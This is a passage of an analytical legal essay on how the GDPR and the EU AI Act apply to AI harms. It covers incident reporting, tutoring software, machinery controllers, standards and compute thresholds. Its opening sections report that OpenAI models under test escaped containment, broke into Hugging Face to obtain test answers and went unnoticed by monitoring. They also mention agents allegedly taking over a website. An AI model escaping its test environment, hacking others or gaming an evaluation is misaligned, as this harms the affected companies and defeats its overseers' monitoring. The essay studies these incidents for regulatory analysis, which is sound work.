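The GDPR also would not have addressed the cause of the intrusion, which was a failure to contain powerful models during a test. Its security duty could require Hugging Face to protect personal data better, and the company did close the weakness and replace the affected credentials. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reports from a presentation by OpenAI staff that OpenAI's monitoring system missed the models' behaviour, which was discovered through an unrelated outage. OpenAI's remedies included stricter controls on its infrastructure and better monitoring of internal tests. The GDPR would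 not require either measure for a model that handles no personal data, however good the model is at breaking into computers.

### The intrusion under the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. It applies whether an AI system causes the harm directly or indirectly, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains.

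The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly fit this definition. Nobody died or fell ill. Even if the platform counts as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, because Hugging Face rebuilt the affected systems. The clean-up cost might amount to serious harm to property, but the Act sets no threshold for serious harm. The fundamental rights category would fit best if personal data had leaked, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised it for this.

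Article 55 requires a developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

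The Act gives no number of days. The Code of Practice does, and OpenAI has signed it. The Code is a voluntary text that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, and its deadlines run from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
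| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the five-day category well, although cyberattacks do not appear in the Act's own definition. A company that follows the Code therefore has clearer instructions than one that relies on the statute. Five days is longer than the GDPR's 72 hours, but the report comes from the company that ran the model and can investigate why it escaped.

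OpenAI's reporting shows how much discretion the vague definition gives developers. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), it also filed a report on an incident in May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software registry RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

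### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

A more basic objection to applying the AI Act here is that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty because the test was internal and the model was unreleased.

That description fits the prototype but not GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a developer's later changes to a model as part of the same model's life. This considerably weakens the objection that the tested version, with its safeguards reduced, was not the version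 OpenAI sold.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise argue that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that future ones may not have to be reported. If OpenAI had run the same test a month earlier, before it launched Sol, both models would have been unreleased and Küsters would have had a much stronger case.

The Commission wants to close this gap through its interpretation of the Act. In Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), a Commission official said that it would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Bot Mutiny's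 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes both positions.

Scannell has the better argument about the words "put into service", which suggest that somebody decided to supply the system for use. The Commission has more support in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. This suggests that the Act covers some activity before release. But that duty applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and a company normally becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The text therefore supports supervising how a company develops a model it sells or will sell, but gives much less support for supervising a prototype it never intends to sell.

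Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that exclusion does not cover the models' accidental escape into the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check whether the system meets the legal requirements.

The Commission's threat of a recall has a similar limit. The Commission could restrict or recall Sol, but it could not recall the prototype, because nobody outside OpenAI had it. For an unreleased model, the useful measures are secure test environments and good monitoring, and it would be best to require them before anything goes wrong.

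If a model that its developer never releases breaks into a company and takes no personal data, the GDPR does not apply, and the AI Act applies only on a disputed reading. Other laws may cover the intrusion. For example, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Bot Mutiny. But a regulator would not learn of an incident from a lawsuit in time to act. Küsters suggests aviation as a better example to follow, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

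### Three other harms

The Hugging Face case is unusual because the harm came from a test. The same questions give varied answers for more ordinary products.

| System and harm | Are personal data central? | GDPR | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A biological design tool, trained on protein sequences, helps someone design a toxin | No | Generally does not apply to the training or the design | May impose no duties, because a specialised tool is neither a general-purpose model nor on the high-risk list |
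| A pricing program uses market data to raise rents across a city | No, though some records may concern tenants | Applies to the tenants' records | Rent setting is not on the high-risk list |
| A hiring filter rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group | Yes | Applies fully | High-risk, with strict duties from December 2027 |

The biological tool is the most worrying case, since the harm could be severe and both laws may fail to cover it. The Commission lists biological risk among the systemic risks that developers must manage under the AI Act, but those duties apply to general-purpose models. A narrow tool that only designs proteins can fall outside them even if it is better at the dangerous task than a chatbot. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

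The relevant law for rents is competition law. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that landlords shared confidential information through its program to avoid competing on price. The department's case did not depend on whether that information identified tenants. If landlords coordinate their prices, tenants pay more even if the program uses no data that identifies them.

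The privacy precedent fits the hiring filter best, because the employer's duties and the applicants' rights all concern the data that the filter uses. Even here, the GDPR handles errors in one person's data better than it handles discrimination. A rejected applicant can find out that the employer recorded the wrong degree, but will have trouble proving discrimination, which shows up in the rejection rates of whole groups. The AI Act's duties to check data quality and manage risk before sale are better suited to finding that pattern, and so is discrimination law, which prohibits the discriminatory result.

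### How broad is "personal data"?

The table is based on the assumption that protein sequences and rent figures are mostly not personal data. *The Law of Everything* (2018), by the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, gives reasons to doubt such assumptions. If she is right, the GDPR might cover nearly all AI harms, and the difference in scope between data law and AI law would largely disappear.

Purtova started from the words "relating to". In 2007 the EU's data protection authorities had advised that information can relate to a person through its content (it is about the person), its purpose (someone uses it to evaluate or influence the person) or its result (its use affects the person). The Court of Justice adopted a similar reading in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. Purtova then considered a street in Eindhoven where sensors recorded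 noise, crowds and weather to help the city predict and prevent trouble. She argued that even the weather data could count as personal data if the city used it to assess or influence identifiable visitors.

On this reasoning, the rent for a flat seems to relate to the tenant, because it affects the tenant and the landlord knows who the tenant is. Hugging Face's internal records probably relate to some of its staff and users as well. The protein sequences are the hardest to classify as personal data, because a sequence from a bacterium does not relate to an identifiable person under any of the three tests.

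The Court of Justice limited this expansion in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the commenters Deloitte would receive their data. The rules for EU bodies use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

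The Court agreed with the EDPS that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. But it rejected the view that coded data are personal data for everyone, since they may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The SRB could identify them, so its duty to inform them applied when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

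The ruling therefore leaves "relating to" very broad but makes "identifiable" depend on who holds the data. A landlord's rent records can be personal data for the landlord but not for a pricing company that receives only floor areas and rents, unless the company can easily match those records to tenants. Purtova was right that any type of information can fall under the GDPR, but after *EDPS v SRB* it is wrong to conclude that all information always does.

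Even if the objection were right and the GDPR applied to every case in the table and to Hugging Face, full compliance could still leave the harm in place. A pricing company could have a legal basis for every record, keep no more than it needs and answer every tenant's request, and rents would still rise. OpenAI could have handled every name in Hugging Face's datasets lawfully, or trained its models to avoid personal data, and those models could still have broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Compliance would help more in the hiring case, because the misuse of applicants' information is part of the harm.

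Purtova feared that a "law of everything", which applied duties as intensive as the GDPR's to all information, would be impossible to follow or enforce. She suggested looking for remedies that do not depend on the concept of personal data.

One practical advantage of broad scope is that it lets an existing regulator intervene. In July 2026 data protection authorities could already investigate, fine and ban processing, while the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. An authority that found personal data in the Hugging Face intrusion could have demanded answers from OpenAI if it accepted the argument that OpenAI was a controller. But the Italian case suggests that such an intervention would have changed how OpenAI handled personal data without making its models less capable.

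## A tutoring program and a machine controller: product-safety rules beside data rules

Most products the AI Act covers are less dangerous than the models that broke into Hugging Face. A tutoring program uses information about pupils, so both the GDPR and the AI Act apply to it. The controller of an industrial machine may use no information about people, in which case only product law applies.

### The tutoring program under the GDPR

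In *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano describes a tutoring program that spends more time on the concepts a pupil struggles with and skips those the pupil already understands. An American entrepreneur who was building one told Garicano that he would not enter the European market because the product would soon be illegal there. Garicano blames both laws for this.

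If a school in Lisbon buys the program, the school is normally the data controller, and the company that runs the program for it is the data processor. The program records each pupil's answers, how long they took and which topics the pupil has mastered, all of which is personal data.

Purpose limitation ties these records to teaching, so the company cannot use them to sell toys to the pupils' parents. It is less clear whether the company may use them to improve the program for other schools. For that use it would be a data controller and need its own legal basis. Under data minimisation, the program may clearly collect the answers and probably the response times, but not a pupil's location. Garicano is right that "collect everything" telemetry is hard to justify under these principles. This is a drawback for developers, who may not know which signals predict learning until somebody has collected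 them.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. It has exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent, but Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, adds that such decisions should not concern a child. The choice of tomorrow's fractions exercise hardly affects a pupil significantly, so Garicano goes too far in inferring that a fully automated lesson path needs human review at each step. Moving the pupil to a lower mathematics class for a year probably does have a significant effect, and a teacher should make that decision. The boundary is blurry, though, because a program that picks slightly easier exercises every day may leave the pupil far behind by the end of the year without making any single significant decision.

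Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets a law in light of its recitals, as Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2025). A school would therefore be unwise to ignore the sentence about children.

A school could follow all of these rules and still use a program that teaches badly. The GDPR's accuracy principle concerns the data about a pupil, so the program must not record a fail for a test the pupil passed. It does not cover whether the lessons help anyone learn.

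### The tutoring program under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI are high-risk. One is education, where the list includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their learning. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system performs only a minor task, such as preparing material for a human assessment, but not if it profiles people. The tutoring program builds a profile of each pupil's abilities, so from December 2027 it will have to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

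| Article | Requirement | Example for the tutoring program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level | Test whether the program holds back pupils with dyslexia |
| 10: data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible | Check that data from American pupils suit Portuguese ones |
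| 11: documentation | Keep technical documents that demonstrate compliance | Describe the design and the test results |
| 12: logging | Record events automatically | Store which level the program recommended, and when |
| 13: instructions | Tell the deployer about the system's performance and limits | Warn schools if it works less well for younger children |
| 14: human oversight | Enable people to supervise the system | Let a teacher overrule a recommended level |
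| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Measure how often the program misjudges what a pupil knows |

Article 10 addresses the common failure of building a system on one population and using it on another. Kaminski and Selbst cite COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Courts in Wisconsin used it before anyone had completed a study validating it for the state's population.

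Data law sometimes hinders this kind of testing. To check whether the program works worse for some ethnic groups, the company needs to know pupils' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act therefore makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. In July 2026 the European Union extended the exception from providers of high-risk systems to deployers, such as the school, and to systems that are not high-risk.

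None of this makes the program illegal. For high-risk systems in education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no official has to approve the product before sale. The entrepreneur's claim is true only of emotion detection. Article 5(1)(f) bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, so the program may not detect a pupil's frustration and adapt to it. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher.

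The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. The program may infer from five wrong answers that a pupil needs an easier exercise, but it may not use a webcam to detect annoyance in the pupil's face. The Act also makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A device that helps treat a pupil's anxiety disorder might qualify, but keeping pupils interested in algebra is not a medical reason.

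Within that scope, though, the ban is stricter than anything in the GDPR, because a parent's consent does not lift it. The scientific case for the ban is reasonable. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) cites a research review that concluded nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. If the technology became reliable, the case would be weaker, but lifting the ban would take a new law.

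### The machine controller and how product law works

An AI controller for a factory robot arm reads the arm's speed, position and motor current, predicts when the arm is about to move dangerously, and stops it. These readings concern a machine, so the GDPR does not apply. It could apply to a different design. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French body that works on occupational risks, mentions vision systems that detect people near a machine, and a camera may record workers whom the employer can identify.

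The EU regulates machines, lifts, toys and medical devices by a common method, the New Legislative Framework, which dates back to 1985 in its original form. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the same method. For the controller it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer states the intended purpose, which is to stop the arm before it injures someone. This determines which rules apply and what the tests have to show.
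2. The law sets essential requirements, which are goals that leave the design open. For machinery, one of them is that a fault in the control system must not create a hazardous situation.
3. Standards organisations turn these goals into technical detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the requirements it covers.
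4. In the conformity assessment, the manufacturer checks the product, its documents and its own procedures against the requirements. For some products an independent testing firm, called a notified body, has to do this.
5. The manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and can then sell it throughout the EU.
6. After the sale, the manufacturer monitors how the product performs, and corrects or recalls it if it turns out to be unsafe. National market surveillance authorities can order a recall.

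The framework is based on the idea that manufacturers know their own products best, and public authorities mostly become involved only at the end. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrast this with medicines, which an authority such as the European Medicines Agency must approve before sale.

The robot arm's controller gets a stricter check than the tutoring program. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Under the AI Act, a provider of AI for schools, hiring or welfare benefits certifies its own system, and Kaminski and Selbst report that European scholars and activists criticise the Act for this. The rules differ partly because notified bodies have tested machines for decades, while there was no comparable profession for testing whether software treats pupils fairly.

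Until July 2026, the controller would have come under both the AI Act and machinery law. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, ended most of this overlap. The Commission must now add requirements matching those of the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer will then need only one conformity assessment. This moves machinery from the horizontal approach to a sectoral one. The amendment requires a consistent level of protection, but EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

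### Accuracy, robustness and physical safety

Some of the AI Act's requirements use the same words as the GDPR with different meanings. Accuracy in the GDPR describes records about people, while in Article 15 of the AI Act it describes the system's performance, which the provider has to measure and disclose to deployers. The robot arm's controller could store every reading correctly and still fail to recognise one dangerous movement in fifty.

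Robustness means that the system keeps working when conditions change or a part fails, for example when dust covers a sensor or a worn bearing produces readings unlike any in the training data. The GDPR's security rules require resilient systems, but only for processing personal data, and the GDPR has no counterpart to the rules on physical safety. Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act also matter for the tutoring program, which cannot physically injure anyone, because they require its provider to find out how often it misjudges pupils and to reduce the harm.

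Product law gives individuals weaker remedies than data law does. A pupil whose record is wrong can demand a correction under the GDPR and sue for damages. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the AI Act gives an injured person no right to sue, and that most of the documentation it requires goes to authorities, not to the public. The pupil can complain to a market surveillance authority but otherwise has to rely on other laws, including the GDPR.

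### The late standards

The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify how many pupils a tutoring program may misjudge. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide this sort of detail. Two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, are responsible for writing them. In 2021 the Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023.

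Work on the standards fell so far behind that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure. If national members and stakeholders respond positively to a draft, the organisations can publish it without the usual formal vote. They address the comments in the next version, so companies may first have to follow a text that the organisations already plan to revise.

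The first standard supporting the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". It covers quality management, a company's internal procedures for compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. The Estonian standards body EVS explains that it mainly helps companies comply with Article 17 and that standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come. CEN-CENELEC's drafts of these are *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

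| Subject | Went out for comment | Delay at that stage | Planned publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | More than 8 months | January 2027 |
| Logging | 28 May 2026 | More than 15 months | May 2027 |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act before publishing the reference that makes authorities presume compliance. For the quality management standard, this took about three months from its adoption. At the same pace, the logging standard would take effect in September 2027, and the maker of the tutoring program would have three months to apply it. A sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 standards published by the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC and 35 in development. These totals make progress look greater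 than it is, because the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

Following a standard is voluntary, so a company may interpret the requirements itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius think this is hard in practice, because following standards is cheaper and legally safer. The Commission can write common specifications where standards are missing. Even guidance on which systems are high-risk was late. *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, shows that the Commission had only a draft in June 2026.

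The GDPR did not depend on harmonised standards in this way. Companies had to comply with its principles from May 2018, even if they found them vague, and authorities and courts later clarified what the principles required.

### "AI is not a toaster"

Critics of the AI Act often object that product-safety law is the wrong model for AI, saying that AI is not a toaster. They have two different complaints, one about fundamental rights and one about the nature of the technology.

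Critics of using product-safety rules to protect rights object that nobody can certify fairness or dignity the way an engineer certifies a machine. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of this objection in their analysis of the 2021 draft, arguing that the real rule-making would happen inside the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, where consumer groups lack the money and expertise to take part and the European Parliament has no veto. Anyone writing a standard for the tutoring program would have to decide how much more often it may misjudge one group of pupils than another, which is a political choice even though engineers can measure the difference.

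Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that ordinary safety standards also contain choices about acceptable risk, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. People broadly agree that a robot arm should not hit anyone, but they disagree about what fairness in a classroom requires. Kaminski and Selbst add that risk regulation assumes people will adopt the technology and that some harm to rights will remain, which is easier to accept for a pinched finger than for discrimination.

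Concern about closed committees has persisted. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the process more open. A complainant had questioned the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee.

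The complaint about technology is that AI is not a fixed product with one use. A toaster leaves the factory finished, but the company behind the tutoring program may replace the underlying model every few months. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also pointed out in 2021 that the draft's division between provider and user did not fit GPT-3, then OpenAI's text generator, because customers could adapt it to almost any purpose. Kaminski and Selbst find that the final Act's core rules are still designed for cases where one company develops a system and another uses it for a particular purpose.

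In 2024 a participant in the negotiations answered both complaints in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On rights, the writer replied that the final Act went well beyond ordinary product law. Lawmakers had added banned practices and a right to an explanation. They had also required certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, although classic product law gives users almost no duties. A public school that buys the tutoring program would have to do this assessment.

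The additions answer the charge that the Act treats a school like a factory. They do less to answer Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, because they leave the system's technical requirements to the same standards bodies and self-assessment.

The writer argued that the Act can adapt to new technology more easily than critics think. The Commission can update most of the annexes, and standards and guidelines supply details that would soon become outdated in a statute. In the writer's view, letting the Commission rewrite definitions and bans as well would have undermined the democratic process, and lawmakers could make those changes through a quick amendment. The AI Omnibus supports the point about amendments, since it added new bans less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. Standards, however, have turned out to be among the slowest parts of the system, which weakens the writer's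 claim about them.

The same writer conceded that the Act might have one major flaw, its emphasis on intended purpose. Almost no AI system has only one narrow use, and a provider can easily say that its system is meant for a use that isn't on the list. The maker of the tutoring program could sell it as a general study assistant and state that schools must not use it to evaluate pupils. If a school used it that way anyway, the Act could treat the school as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, including a conformity assessment that few schools could carry out on software they didn't write.

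The AI Omnibus gave more weight to the provider's description of a system in deciding what counts as a safety component. Under its preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce danger. Systems meant only to optimise performance don't qualify. A manufacturer might therefore describe the robot arm's controller as a tool for faster production. However, the new definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so the controller should still count if its failure could cause the arm to hit someone. Annex III has no equivalent failure test for the tutoring program.

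### Which model is to blame

The privacy model causes several of the entrepreneur's problems. Data minimisation restricts a product that improves by observing its users, and Article 22 is poorly suited to a program that makes hundreds of tiny decisions. But the GDPR's largest shortcoming in these two cases, which an AI law copied from it would share, is that it sets no standard for how well the program teaches and does not apply to the robot arm's controller at all.

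The late standards, private rule-making and self-certification of systems that affect rights all come from the product model. These problems are tolerable for machinery, where engineers have long experience and mostly agree on the goal, but considerably worse for schools. The ban on inferring emotions comes from neither model. It exists because lawmakers decided that certain uses were unacceptable. Both models use vague terms, and a company has as much trouble interpreting an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the AI Act as security "appropriate to the risk" under the GDPR.

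The GDPR and the AI Act both rely on a purpose that the company states for itself, but the flaw that the IAPP writer identified is specific to the product model. A narrow purpose restricts the controller under the GDPR, whereas it can release the provider from the high-risk rules under the AI Act. The maker of the tutoring program therefore has a reason to describe its data use broadly and its product narrowly.

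## Developers of general-purpose models: regulating a company outside any sector

The company behind a tutoring program may not have trained the model inside it. Many firms build their products on a general-purpose model that they rent or download from a developer such as OpenAI or Mistral AI. That developer belongs to no sector with its own regulator, although its decisions affect all of its customers' products.

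### One model in a bank, a hospital and a school

Suppose a developer trains a language model and offers it to other organizations. A bank uses the model to assess loan applications, a medical software firm builds it into a diagnosis tool for hospitals, and a school uses it to mark essays.

| Use | Main regulator | What the regulator can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan assessments | Banking supervisor | Whether the bank understands its tools and lends soundly |
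| Diagnosis tool | Medical device authority | Evidence that the tool is accurate and safe for patients |
| Essay marking | Education ministry or school inspectorate | Whether pupils get fair marks and can challenge them |

All three uses are high-risk under the AI Act, but the AI Omnibus postponed the strict duties. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks welcomed the delay but would still have to tell customers about their chatbots from August 2026.

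Suppose the developer rewarded confident answers during training, so the model rarely expresses uncertainty. The bank's assistant misreads an applicant's income without flagging any doubt. The diagnosis tool presents a guess as a finding, and the school's program gives a firm mark to an essay it misinterpreted. Each regulator can find the fault in one product and order the bank, the software firm or the school to fix it or stop using the model. None can order the developer to change how it trains the model, and none has much reason to notice that the other two found the same fault.

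Sector regulators are even less able to see the developer's other decisions, such as which dangerous texts to filter out of the training data, how long to test the model before release and which employees can copy the weights. These decisions may have no visible effect on a loan or a diagnosis. Financial supervisors come closest to overseeing the developer, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets them supervise technology suppliers that are critical to the financial system. But that law concerns outages and security, and an overconfident model can run without interruption. A data protection authority can supervise the developer and all three customers, but only over their use of personal data.

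### Who is responsible under each law

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides why and how to use particular personal data, so one company can have different roles for the same model. The developer is the controller for the personal data in its training text, because it chose to train on that text. When a bank sends a loan application to the developer's servers, the bank is the controller and the developer is normally its processor.

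If the medical software firm downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never receives patients' data and is neither controller nor processor for that use. The GDPR then gives the developer no duties towards those patients, even if a flaw in the model causes wrong diagnoses.

The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Fashion ID* (2019). A German online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards, because the shop did not control that. A developer whose customers download its model is even less involved in handling their data than the shop was in handling its visitors' data.

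Making the controller, here the bank, responsible makes sense for personal data, because the bank knows why it needs an applicant's income and the developer doesn't know that the applicant exists. It works badly for a defect in the model, which the bank can't properly inspect or repair. The GDPR's preamble only encourages product makers to consider data protection, while the binding duty to build in safeguards falls on the controller. A large bank can pass some of that duty on to the developer by contract, but a school usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

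Under the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by developing it and placing it on the EU market, even if it decides nothing about loans or patients. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assign roles along the supply chain. If the developer supplies its model to a European software firm, the developer is the provider of the model and the firm is the provider of the system it builds. A hospital that uses the system is the deployer. If the developer instead supplies an American firm that sells its product in Europe, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the American firm becomes the model's provider, so that every model in use in the EU has a responsible provider.

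The Act may apply to a developer that doesn't sell its model. The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. The Commission's reading somewhat strengthens the argument for applying the Act to the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face, though a test of hacking skills is not obviously essential to any service.

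The roles in the AI Act can also be hard to separate. A bank that builds its own loan assistant is both provider and deployer, and a customer that substantially changes a system it bought can become a provider. In Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025), Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM says that comparisons with the GDPR don't always fit because "there are so many more actors in the AI chain".

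In the same article, Keith Enright, Google's former chief privacy officer, takes a more favourable view of the precedent. He says the skills companies developed for the GDPR will help them demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. This is plausible for the bank, which already knows how to list its suppliers, write contracts with them and assess risks before launching a product. Those skills are less helpful to a developer deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, because complying with the GDPR gave no one practice in making that decision.

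### How the AI Act identifies these developers

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, which are hard to measure. The European Commission's guidelines therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute.

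The compute threshold is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither is a chess program. A smaller model can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they have to estimate the total before the main training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the best ones. It can't use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing the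 risk, not as evidence that there is none.

For many language models, the guidelines offer a simple estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about 6 operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

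| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below the general-purpose line |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with a presumption of systemic risk |

The model with 70 billion parameters would cross the upper threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, which would not change any of the three results. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached.

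Neither threshold has changed since the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission had raised the lower one from 10²² to 10²³ while drafting the guidelines. The AI Omnibus did not change the upper one, and the Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, still lists it as 10²⁵. The Commission must adjust this figure "when necessary" and can do so without a new law.

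As long as the threshold stays fixed, it will match the definition behind it less and less, because the definition depends on the most advanced models, which keep improving. A new model that barely crosses 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 is probably far behind the best, so its developer has a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption. The guidelines provide for such cases, since the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

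### What training compute misses

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the fullest criticism of compute thresholds. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that reasons about a question before it answers. o1 did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming, and it does better still with more time to think. The computing for that thinking happens when somebody uses the model, so it doesn't count as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming.

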